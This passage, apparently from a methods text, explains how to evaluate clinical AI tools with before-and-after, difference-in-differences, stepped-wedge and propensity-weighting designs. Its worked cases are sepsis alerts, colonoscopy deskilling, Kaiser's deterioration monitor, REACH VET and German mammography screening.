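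The evidence that care improved is stronger. Forecasts for the treatment measures hardly differ from the earlier rates, so those results depend much less on the model. Compliance with the full set of sepsis steps rose by 5.0 points (2.4 to 8.0) and rose at both hospitals. The gains in antibiotics and fluids were only just significant.

These improvements seem too small to explain the fall in deaths. About five more patients in every 100 received all the recommended steps. To prevent 1.9 deaths per 100 patients, those steps would have had to save nearly two of the five. Patients may also have benefited from faster treatment within the time limits, which these measures would miss. Boussina and colleagues point out that patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. But nurses are more likely to promise this for patients who look very ill, and doctors treat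 such patients faster anyway.

Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves more disadvantaged patients. Preparation, including staff education, began about six months before the launch, so some of its effect may already appear in the earlier period. Boussina and colleagues report no other quality improvement projects at the time, which removes one rival explanation. They did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, although earlier work suggested that four in five alerts at this threshold would be false alarms. The study defined sepsis partly by clinicians' orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, so the alert may have changed which patients were counted. The study gives fairly good evidence that staff treated sepsis more promptly, but weak evidence that fewer patients died.

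### Colonoscopy without the AI

A before-and-after study can also examine how a tool affects work done without it. During a colonoscopy, AI software marks suspicious areas on the live video to help the endoscopist find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Critics worry that doctors who get used to the marks may search less carefully when the software is off, a problem known as deskilling.

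Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial of screening. A processor turned the AI on or off automatically according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

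Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists came to rely on the software and became less focused without it. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when they had AI, which supports this explanation.

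Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload might have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits was more likely. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Those data could have shown whether endoscopists hurried through longer lists.

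The results at each centre raise the possibility of regression to the mean:

| Centre | Detection before | Detection after | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues concede could be regression to the mean. That would explain why the centres' rates converged, but it would not easily explain the overall fall, because the two centres with the lowest initial rates should then have improved, and neither did. Detection may still have been unusually high across all the centres that autumn. With only one period before the tool was switched on and one after, nobody can tell how much detection normally varies from quarter to quarter.

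Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that did use AI, also below the original 28.4%. We would expect this if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier, but also if the endoscopists had become less vigilant in general and the software made up for only part of the loss.

If the deskilling is real, it affects randomised trials too. Trials usually compare assisted with unassisted examinations, sometimes by the same doctors. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the unassisted rate was higher before anyone used AI. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used the software.

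Several letters followed. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let doctors' ability to work without AI lapse. They proposed regular practice with the AI off. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

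Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 endoscopists in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before AI, with it and after its removal. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured different outcomes. The adjusted odds were almost unchanged among the seven less experienced endoscopists, but these endoscopists were still gaining experience, which could have hidden some deskilling.

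Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so the effect may disappear once the software is gone. Continued AI use does not easily explain why a Japanese study found a different result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes how Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unassisted work, even though the endoscopists kept using AI for other patients. Some of that team had developed the software, and three years is long enough for skills to improve for other reasons. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers say that studies of deskilling differ too much to support definitive conclusions. The Polish result is a reason to monitor unassisted detection, but it does not establish that AI lowers it.

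### How much these studies can support

Some biostatisticians are much stricter, arguing that most published evaluations of clinical AI either measure no patient outcomes or use designs too biased to show that a tool is safe or useful. They say adjustment does not remove this bias, because the important differences between periods are often unrecorded. They consider remaining confounding a fatal flaw, and object when authors list it as a limitation but still recommend the tool. They think hospitals should randomise before relying on a model, and that trials built into routine care can do this quickly.

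The argument is convincing when a study simply compares two averages, and researchers often concede it. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of AI support for people who audit mental health records, acknowledges that changes in documentation, case mix or auditors' instructions could explain its before-and-after results. It recommends a randomised crossover, in which the same auditors would work with and without the AI's advice in random order. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends, case mix and season as possible explanations of the Polish result.

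The objection is serious when a realistic rival explanation could be as large as the estimated effect, so it does not rule out every study without randomisation. Coronary admissions in Sicily fell by 11% just as a smoking ban began, and it would take an unusual coincidence for something else to have caused that drop. COMPOSER's estimated effect was 1.9 points, which an ordinary difference between winters could produce.

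A hospital can rule out many rival explanations with little extra work. Monthly data from several years before the launch would show the trend and the usual effect of winter. Publishing the analysis plan in advance would stop researchers from choosing the statistical model that makes the tool look best. A control outcome from the same department would reveal changes in staffing or workload. Reporting the raw change beside the forecast would show readers how much of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model.

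A placebo launch date tests the forecast directly. The analyst pretends that the alert started a year earlier, forecasts the following months and compares the forecast with the actual death rate. If the forecast misses by two percentage points before the alert existed, an apparent benefit of 1.9 points means little. The San Diego study would need data from before 2021 for this test, because its series has only 11 months before the placebo date.

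None of these measures can separate a tool's effect from that of another change that happens on the same day and affects the same patients. The surest remedy is to choose the launch date at random, preferably a different one for each site. If the four Polish centres had started using AI in randomly chosen months spread over a year or more, the suspension of screening would have come before the AI at some centres and after it at others.

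## Comparing sites that adopt a tool at different times

When hospitals launch a tool on different dates, analysts can use a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group. In the simplest case, a health system gives a sepsis alert to some of its hospitals on 1 January, and the analyst compares deaths in the year before with deaths in the year after:

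| Hospitals | Mortality before | Mortality after | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the alert | 10% | 8% | −2 |
| Without the alert | 10% | 9% | −1 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Mortality fell by 2 points at the hospitals with the alert and by 1 point at those without it, so the estimated effect of the alert is a 1-point reduction. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would have given an estimate of 2 points.

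### What has to be true

Let m be the percentage of patients who would have died at the exposed hospitals after January without the alert. Nobody can observe m, but adding and subtracting it splits the estimate in two:

(8 − 10) − (9 − 10) = (8 − m) + [(m − 10) − (9 − 10)]

The first term on the right is the alert's effect. The term in square brackets is the difference between the two groups' trends without the alert. The parallel-trends assumption is that this difference is zero. If m is 9, the assumption holds and the alert lowered mortality by 1 point. If the exposed hospitals also hired more nurses that year and m is 8.5, the alert lowered mortality by only half a point.

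The calculation also assumes no anticipation, which means that the tool does not affect outcomes before its launch. A hospital that trains its nurses in the autumn may save some patients before the alert launches in January. That would lower its pre-launch death rate, and the calculation would underestimate the effect of the whole programme.

The two groups may start at different levels, but then the estimated effect can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose mortality falls from 10% to 8% with the alert and from 5% to 4% without it. Subtracting one drop from the other gives a benefit of 1 percentage point, but both rates fell by a fifth, so an analysis of ratios finds no effect. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) advises researchers to justify parallel trends for the scale they use.

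If the two groups' death rates moved together for several years before the launch, they probably respond the same way to winters, epidemics and national guidelines. This supports the parallel-trends assumption but cannot prove it, because the assumption concerns the months after the launch. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable". For example, a new medical director might buy the alert and rewrite the sepsis protocol in the same month, which the earlier trends would not reveal.

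### How the usual regression can go wrong

Health systems rarely have one launch date. With staggered adoption, sites start using the tool one after another, often until every site has it. Analysts have usually handled this with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Yₛₜ = αₛ + λₜ + βDₛₜ + eₛₜ

Yₛₜ is the outcome at site s in period t, αₛ is the site's usual level, λₜ is the effect of anything that affects all sites equally in that period, and eₛₜ is random variation. Dₛₜ is 1 if the site has the tool in that period and 0 if not, so β should be the tool's effect.

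Consider three hospitals where mortality would stay at 12% without an alert. The alert lowers it by 1 point in the first quarter of use, 3 points in the second and 5 in the third, as nurses learn to trust it:

| Hospital | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, launches in quarter 2 | 12% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| B, launches in quarter 3 | 12% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| C, launches in quarter 4 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 11% |

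The alert lowers mortality by an average of 2.3 points over the six hospital-quarters when it is running, but the regression estimates β as exactly zero.

Hospitals that already have the alert can be misleading controls. In quarter 4, mortality falls by 1 point at hospital C, which has just launched the alert, and by 2 points at hospital A, where the alert is still becoming more effective. If the analyst uses A as the control for C, the alert appears to have raised C's mortality by 1 point.

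The regression makes such comparisons automatically. Its β is a weighted sum of the six true effects, and when every hospital has data for every quarter, each weight is proportional to

1 − (share of quarters in which this hospital has the alert) − (share of hospitals with the alert this quarter) + (share of all hospital-quarters with the alert)

For A in quarter 4, this is 1 − 0.75 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.25. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives:

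| Hospital | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | | | 0.3 |

A's 5-point benefit in quarter 4 therefore lowers the estimate and cancels all the other benefits. If the effect instead faded from 5 points to 3 and then 1, the regression would estimate a benefit of 6 points, more than the alert achieved in any quarter. The weights don't bias the estimate if the effect is the same at every site and time.

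Negative weights, a major concern among economists, may seldom overturn a published result. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) re-estimated 1,430 staggered-adoption analyses from 116 economics papers. Replacing the usual regression with one of two newer methods changed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method. Much of this sign-switching was noise, and Hull put the probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at only 0.7% to 2.4%.

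This is less reassuring for hospitals, because a health system that gives the tool to every site has no sites that never adopt it. In Hull's sample, about 40% of units on average never adopted the policy, and reversals under one of the newer methods were rarer where that share was larger.

### Estimating one launch group at a time

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by never using a site that already has the tool as a control. They define a separate effect for each launch group g, meaning the sites that launch in period g, and each later period t:

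ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | launched in period g]

To estimate the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), the analyst takes the change in the group's outcome from period g − 1, the last period before the group adopts the tool, to period t. The analyst then subtracts the change over the same periods at sites that never adopt the tool or have not yet adopted it.

In the three-hospital example, A's mortality falls by 1 point from quarter 1 to quarter 2 while B's and C's stay at 12%, so the estimate is −1 point. By quarter 3, mortality has fallen by 3 points at A and has not changed at C, the only hospital not yet using the tool, so the estimate is −3 points. The estimate for B's first quarter of use is −1 point, and all three estimates are correct.

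The analyst can average these estimates by launch group, by calendar period or by time since launch. Averaging by time since launch shows whether the benefit grows, and averaging by launch group shows whether early adopters gained more than the rest.

No method of this kind can estimate the effects in quarter 4, because every hospital has adopted the tool by then. *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall*, a study of outpatient numbers in nine hospital departments, had the same limitation. The last departments launched the system in October 2025, so the researchers could estimate effects only up to September and had to report the later months descriptively.

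An alternative called imputation fits the site and period effects using only observations without the tool. The analyst then predicts what each site's outcome would have been without the tool and subtracts this from the actual outcome. Imputation has the same limit, since *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes that nobody can estimate a period effect once every unit has the treatment. Both methods usually lose some precision. In Hull's sample, standard errors were 9% larger on average with imputation and 40% larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach.

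Researchers often display the results in an event-study plot, which shows the estimated effect against time relative to launch, with a confidence interval at each point. Points before the launch should lie close to zero. A steady drift among these points suggests that the trends were not parallel, and a sudden change just before the launch may indicate anticipation.

The confidence intervals around the pre-launch estimates matter as much as the estimates themselves. If each interval extends 3 points in either direction, the plot cannot rule out an earlier difference in trends large enough to explain a 1-point effect. *Hospital Management Models and Cancer Care Outcomes in Brazil*, a study of hospitals in São Paulo, had imprecise pre-adoption estimates that changed direction from quarter to quarter, and rightly concluded that the plot did not establish parallel trends.

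### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

Marafino and colleagues evaluated follow-up calls after discharge at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which also runs a programme called Advance Alert Monitor to detect deterioration in ward patients. Every hour, a logistic regression estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, the software alerts specially trained nurses who work remotely. They check the record and contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. Ward staff do not see the alerts directly.

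After a pilot at two hospitals, the other 19 launched the tool between August 2016 and January 2019. The three where managers expected the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. Geography and the availability of implementation teams determined the order of the other 16.

To make a fair comparison, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) needed to know which patients would have triggered an alert at hospitals without the programme. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, they used stored records from all 19 hospitals to calculate patients' past scores. They found 28,462 hospital stays in which the patient reached the alert threshold but nobody responded to an alert, and 15,487 in which the patient reached it while the programme was running.

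Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 20.4% of patients died without the programme and 15.8% with it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues report an absolute fall of 3.8 percentage points, but applying the relative risk to the 20.4% mortality gives only 3.3 points. They estimate that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year (209 to 831).

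If Kaiser's hospitals were simply getting better, patients who never reached the threshold should have benefited too, but their relative risk of death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02). In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2024) describe a similar programme, evaluated by Winslow and colleagues, in which deaths also fell among patients without alerts, and suspect that staff training and new routines contributed.

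This check gives less support to Kaiser's result for intensive care. The relative risk of admission was 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) for patients who reached the threshold and 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) for those who did not, so a change affecting all patients may explain much of the fall.

Gallo and colleagues list the Kaiser study among those open to bias because they report associations or before-and-after comparisons. That is a little harsh, because the regression compares hospitals in the same months and adjusts for each hospital's usual mortality and for patients' severity. But it estimates a single effect for the programme, much like a two-way fixed-effects regression. The study probably understates the benefit if it grew with experience, and may exaggerate it if it faded.

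The hospitals that launched last give more cause for doubt. Six launched in or after mid-November 2018, and the study ended on 28 February 2019. According to the published figures, mortality across these six fell from about 20% before launch to about 11% afterwards. At the first hospital, which ran the programme for two and a half years, it fell from 20% to 15%. A programme is unlikely to work best in its first few weeks, especially in winter. Mortality may already have been falling before these launches, but the regression should largely correct for that.

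Incomplete follow-up may be another reason. Escobar and colleagues counted patients with missing or incomplete outcomes as alive. If follow-up stopped when the study did, it would have missed some deaths after alerts in February 2019, when every hospital had the programme. This probably had little effect on the overall result, because few of the alerts came in that month.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. The researchers calculated it by resampling patients within each hospital, which does not account for changes at particular hospitals that are unrelated to the programme, such as a new intensive care unit. Four hospitals contributed 60% of the stays with the programme, so a change at one of them could shift the estimate.

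It is also unclear how the programme saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks, treatments or changes in care directives, and they concede that a broad change in hospital culture could explain the result. Such a culture change would have had to help the sickest patients much more than the others, which is possible because the programme put rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock. An earlier randomised trial of deterioration alerts, by Kollef and colleagues, found shorter stays but no reduction in deaths, although it was much smaller. The Kaiser study is good evidence that the whole programme reduced deaths, but another hospital could not expect the same benefit from the software alone.

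### A staggered launch with little overlap

The Korean study *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a staggered launch can turn into a before-and-after comparison. It examined DeepCARS, which uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest on the ward within 24 hours. Three hospitals without rapid response teams launched the software at different times. They trained staff to interpret the score but did not require a particular response. Several authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

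Across 164,761 admissions, the adjusted rate of cardiac arrest was 21% lower with the software (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.96), and deaths were 15% lower (0.85, 0.79 to 0.90). But the study included hospitals with and without the software at the same time only from 2023 to February 2024, so Kim and colleagues left calendar year out of their main analysis. That analysis would therefore attribute any general improvement in survival between 2022 and 2025 to the software.

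Another analysis compared matched patients from the same hospital and calendar year, and found a larger fall in deaths (0.71, 0.57 to 0.89). At each hospital, only the launch year can include patients from both before and after the launch, so this analysis still compares earlier patients with later ones, but over a shorter time. A national disruption to Korean healthcare in 2024 also overlapped with almost all of one hospital's period with the software.

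The size of the fall in deaths is hard to explain. A rate ratio of 0.85 implies that the software prevented about 170 deaths, but only 1,240 admissions triggered an alert while it was running. If all the benefit came through alerts, the alerts would have saved about one in seven of those patients. Staff could also see scores too low to trigger an alert, so some of the benefit may have gone to other patients, but the study did not record how staff responded.

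Three hospitals are also too few for the usual confidence intervals to be reliable. For this reason, Hull excluded analyses with fewer than ten effective clusters, such as hospitals or regions.

### Suicide-risk flags for veterans

Sometimes every site starts using a tool at the same time. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, began using its REACH VET programme nationally in 2017. Each month, an algorithm identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator informs their clinicians, who are supposed to review each patient's care and contact the patient.

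*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of patients rather than facilities, because no facility was still waiting to adopt the tool. People often enter the highest-risk group after a crisis, such as a suicide attempt, and then improve even without extra help. They tend to improve more than the obvious controls, patients in the next tier, whose risk falls between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. The parallel trends assumption failed for most outcomes.

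McCarthy and colleagues therefore used a triple difference, which subtracts one difference-in-differences from another. They ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to see how much more the top tier improved than the next one without it. This is the calculation for psychiatric admissions, where each figure is the average change per person from the six months before identification to the six months after:

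| Period | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| With the programme | −0.77 | −0.55 | −0.22 |
| Triple difference | | | −0.06 |

(The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The top tier's trend can differ from the next tier's, but the difference must be the same in both periods. Small differences in earlier trends remained for most outcomes after this correction.

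Both columns below come from the study, and all figures cover the six months after identification. The researchers used an ordinary difference-in-differences for new safety plans and deaths, which have no earlier measurement.

| Outcome | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Adjusted for age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per person | +0.39 (0.09 to 0.70) | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
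| Outpatient mental health visits per person | +0.54 (−0.38 to 1.46) | +0.72 (−0.43 to 1.87) |
| Psychiatric admissions per person | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.05) | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
| Days with an emergency visit per person | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |
| New suicide safety plan, percentage points | +3.6 (2.7 to 4.6) | +7.7 (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Recorded suicide attempt, percentage points | −2 (−3 to −2) | −5 (−6 to −3) |
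| Death by suicide, percentage points | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) | +0.07 (−0.06 to 0.19) |

The programme appears to have improved care modestly, but the evidence on suicide attempts is weaker. Adjusting for age and sex more than doubles the estimate, although the groups differed little in either. The adjusted models for such outcomes generally estimate ratios, so the increase may come from the change of scale, and the smaller, unadjusted estimate is safer to rely on.

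The recording of attempts may also have changed. If facilities recorded attempts more thoroughly by 2017, more people would have entered the top tier with a recent attempt on file, and the later drop would look larger even without the programme. But clinicians who follow patients more closely may learn of more attempts, which would hide part of a real benefit.

Deaths are easier to count but very rare. In the mortality analysis, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients died by suicide within six months. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would need about 430,000 observations to detect a 10% reduction, nearly three times as many as they had.

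Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and still found no association with suicide. The hazard ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24), which is compatible with a substantial benefit or moderate harm. They estimate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

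Even a very effective programme for the veterans flagged by the REACH VET model would prevent few veteran suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that the model missed 98.1% of deaths by suicide.

### Drawing the launch order by lot

A health system that cannot launch everywhere at once can choose the order at random. This turns the roll-out into a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site or clinician starts without the tool and gets it at a randomly assigned time. Managers may accept this more readily than an ordinary trial because everyone eventually gets the tool.

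Randomizing the order in which hospitals adopt a tool removes the main reason to doubt parallel trends. Hospitals that volunteer to go first may have better managers or a worsening death rate, but a lottery is unrelated to either. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* shows that, with two periods, random timing is equivalent to an ordinary experiment in which the earlier outcome is a baseline characteristic. With few sites, large differences can still arise by chance. A hospital that knows its launch date can also start changing its care in anticipation.

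Analysts must still model calendar time. Suppose the three hospitals in the earlier example launched in random order, the alert had no effect, and mortality was falling everywhere by 0.5 points a quarter. Hospital-quarters with the alert come 1.7 quarters later on average than those without it, so a simple comparison would show a benefit of 0.8 points. The error is the same for every launch order. Including an effect for each period removes this error, but the two-way fixed-effects regression can still mislead if the alert's benefit grows over time. The analyst may therefore need separate estimates for each launch group here too.

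The University of Wisconsin used this design for note-writing software. Its health system had bought licences regardless of the trial, but could not practically give the software to everyone at once (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025, *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*). The researchers recruited 66 clinicians from eight specialties and randomly assigned them to three waves over 24 weeks, balancing the waves by specialty. The primary outcome is a survey score for professional well-being.

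Well-being could easily change over those 24 weeks without the software. The trial began in October 2024, so a busy winter might exhaust clinicians in every wave. Clinicians still waiting for the software show how large that change is. But clinicians know whether they have the software, and those impatient for it may report lower well-being while they wait, which would make the software look more beneficial than it is.

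An unplanned roll-out may leave very few people to compare. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, attempted a difference-in-differences analysis, but only two or three clinicians represented the AI users before the main launch. They were already using the software, so even a larger group would not have provided a true "before" measurement. The time AI users took to complete notes rose by an estimated 5 hours relative to the comparison group, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.34).

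The Wisconsin team also uses difference-in-differences to monitor the software. In each four-week window, they compare users with clinicians still waiting for it on changes in time spent on notes, work outside normal hours and how often they use the software. During preparations with 20 clinicians, a new note template left out the list of diagnoses, and the accuracy of diagnostic coding fell from 79% to 35%. The estimated rise in daily time in notes was 0.43 hours, but with so few clinicians the interval included zero (−0.05 to 0.91). A manual review of 797 visits, rather than the monitoring, revealed the problem. Once the last wave has the software, the team will have no waiting clinicians to compare with users, so it may be hard to distinguish the effects of a faulty template from those of a busy month.

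## When clinicians choose whether to use the tool

Once every site has a tool, analysts often compare patients whose clinicians used it with patients whose clinicians did not. This comparison is weaker than any of the earlier ones because the clinician, rather than an alert threshold or a launch schedule, determines which group a patient falls into. The clinician's choice may depend on how the patient looks, how busy the shift is and how skilled the clinician is, all of which also affect the outcome.

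### How much users can differ from non-users

In July 2023 a Melbourne hospital made colonoscopy AI available for all elective procedures and let its endoscopists decide when to switch it on. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, grouped seven endoscopists by how often they used it, according to the nurses' recollections:

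| Use of the AI | Endoscopists | Adenoma detection before | Adenoma detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every procedure | 2 | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| 50–99% of procedures | 4 | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| Never | 1 | 23.6% | 14.3% |

After the launch, constant users' adenoma detection rate was 44 percentage points higher than the non-user's, but the gap was already 41 points before anyone had the AI. The non-user performed only 14 procedures after the launch, so the non-user's rate for that period is very uncertain, but the other two groups show the same problem. Constant users' rate was still 16 points higher than occasional users' after the launch, even though the constant users' rate had fallen and the occasional users' had risen.

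The choice can also vary from patient to patient. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that physicians spent an average of 173 seconds on documentation for emergency visits with note-writing software and 254 seconds for those without it. Adjusting for recorded characteristics reduced the gap from 81 seconds to 73 (95% confidence interval 64 to 81). If physicians leave the software off when a patient is confused or the history is complicated, those notes would have taken longer anyway.

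Clinicians sometimes use a tool more because it helps them. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians who used the software for more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often. Frequent use may save more time, but clinicians who save time with the software are also more likely to keep using it, so making the other 68% use it more would not necessarily save them as much time.

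### What weighting can balance

Analysts often try to make users and non-users comparable with a propensity score, the probability that a clinician uses the tool for a particular patient, given the patient's and clinician's recorded characteristics. Call this probability e. Overlap weighting gives each patient the following weight:

weight = 1 − e if the clinician used the tool

weight = e if the clinician did not

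A patient therefore counts most when the clinician made the less likely choice. Suppose radiologists read 10,000 easy scans and 10,000 hard ones. They use an AI tool for 80% of the easy scans and 20% of the hard ones, and it raises the proportion in which they find cancer by one percentage point:

| Scans | Number | Cancers found | Overlap weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with the tool | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 0.2 |
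| Easy, without it | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 0.8 |
| Hard, with the tool | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 0.8 |
| Hard, without it | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 0.2 |

A raw comparison gives detection rates of 2.8% with the tool and 4.2% without it, so the tool appears harmful. After weighting, easy and hard scans each make up half of both groups. The rates become 4% with the tool and 3% without it, which recovers the true effect.

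Inverse probability weighting, an older method, weights users by 1/e and non-users by 1/(1 − e), where e is the estimated probability of using the tool. If e is 0.99, one non-user counts as 100 patients, so a few unusual cases can dominate the result. Overlap weights never exceed 1 and give little weight to clinicians who almost always or almost never use the tool. The estimate therefore applies mainly to cases where clinicians could plausibly have either used the tool or not.

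Neither method balances anything that the propensity score leaves out. If radiologists read the most worrying of the hard scans without the tool, weighting will equalise the number of hard scans in the two groups but not how worrying those scans are.

### German radiologists and the AI viewer

This problem arose in PRAIM, a study of breast cancer screening in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discusses any that either finds suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in an AI viewer made by Vara, which employs some of the paper's authors.

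The AI viewer tags examinations that look clearly normal. If a radiologist finds nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI rates as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompts the radiologist to look again. The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist submitted the report through the AI viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

Radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. That software often had better zoom functions, and using the same software as colleagues made consensus conferences easier. Because of this switching, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of it during data collection and had to replace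 their original analysis plan.

They used overlap weighting, with a propensity score based on the normal tag and the "reader set", the particular combination of radiologists who read the examination:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted | Weighted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
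| Women recalled for more tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) |

Weighting more than doubled the AI group's advantage in detection, from 0.4 to 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women. We would expect this increase, because radiologists had left more of the suspicious examinations in the control group. But weighting also lowered the AI group's relative recall rate, although giving both groups the same share of normal tags should have raised it. This is probably because the reader sets differed, and radiologists who recall many women used the AI viewer more often.

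The normal tag is also a crude measure of suspicion. Among examinations without the tag, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. This difference would slightly favour the AI. Balancing the tags does not remove it, but balancing the reader sets might. Radiologists who checked the worklist and then switched software had already seen part of the AI's output, so some control readings were not really free of AI, which could hide some of its benefit.

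Eisemann and colleagues found that adding age, breast density, screening round and supervision to the propensity score did not change the detection result. They also ran a placebo test with a sham intervention, found a difference of 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%) and concluded that no confounding remained. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval allows a bias of about 10% in either direction, which is more than half of the estimated effect.

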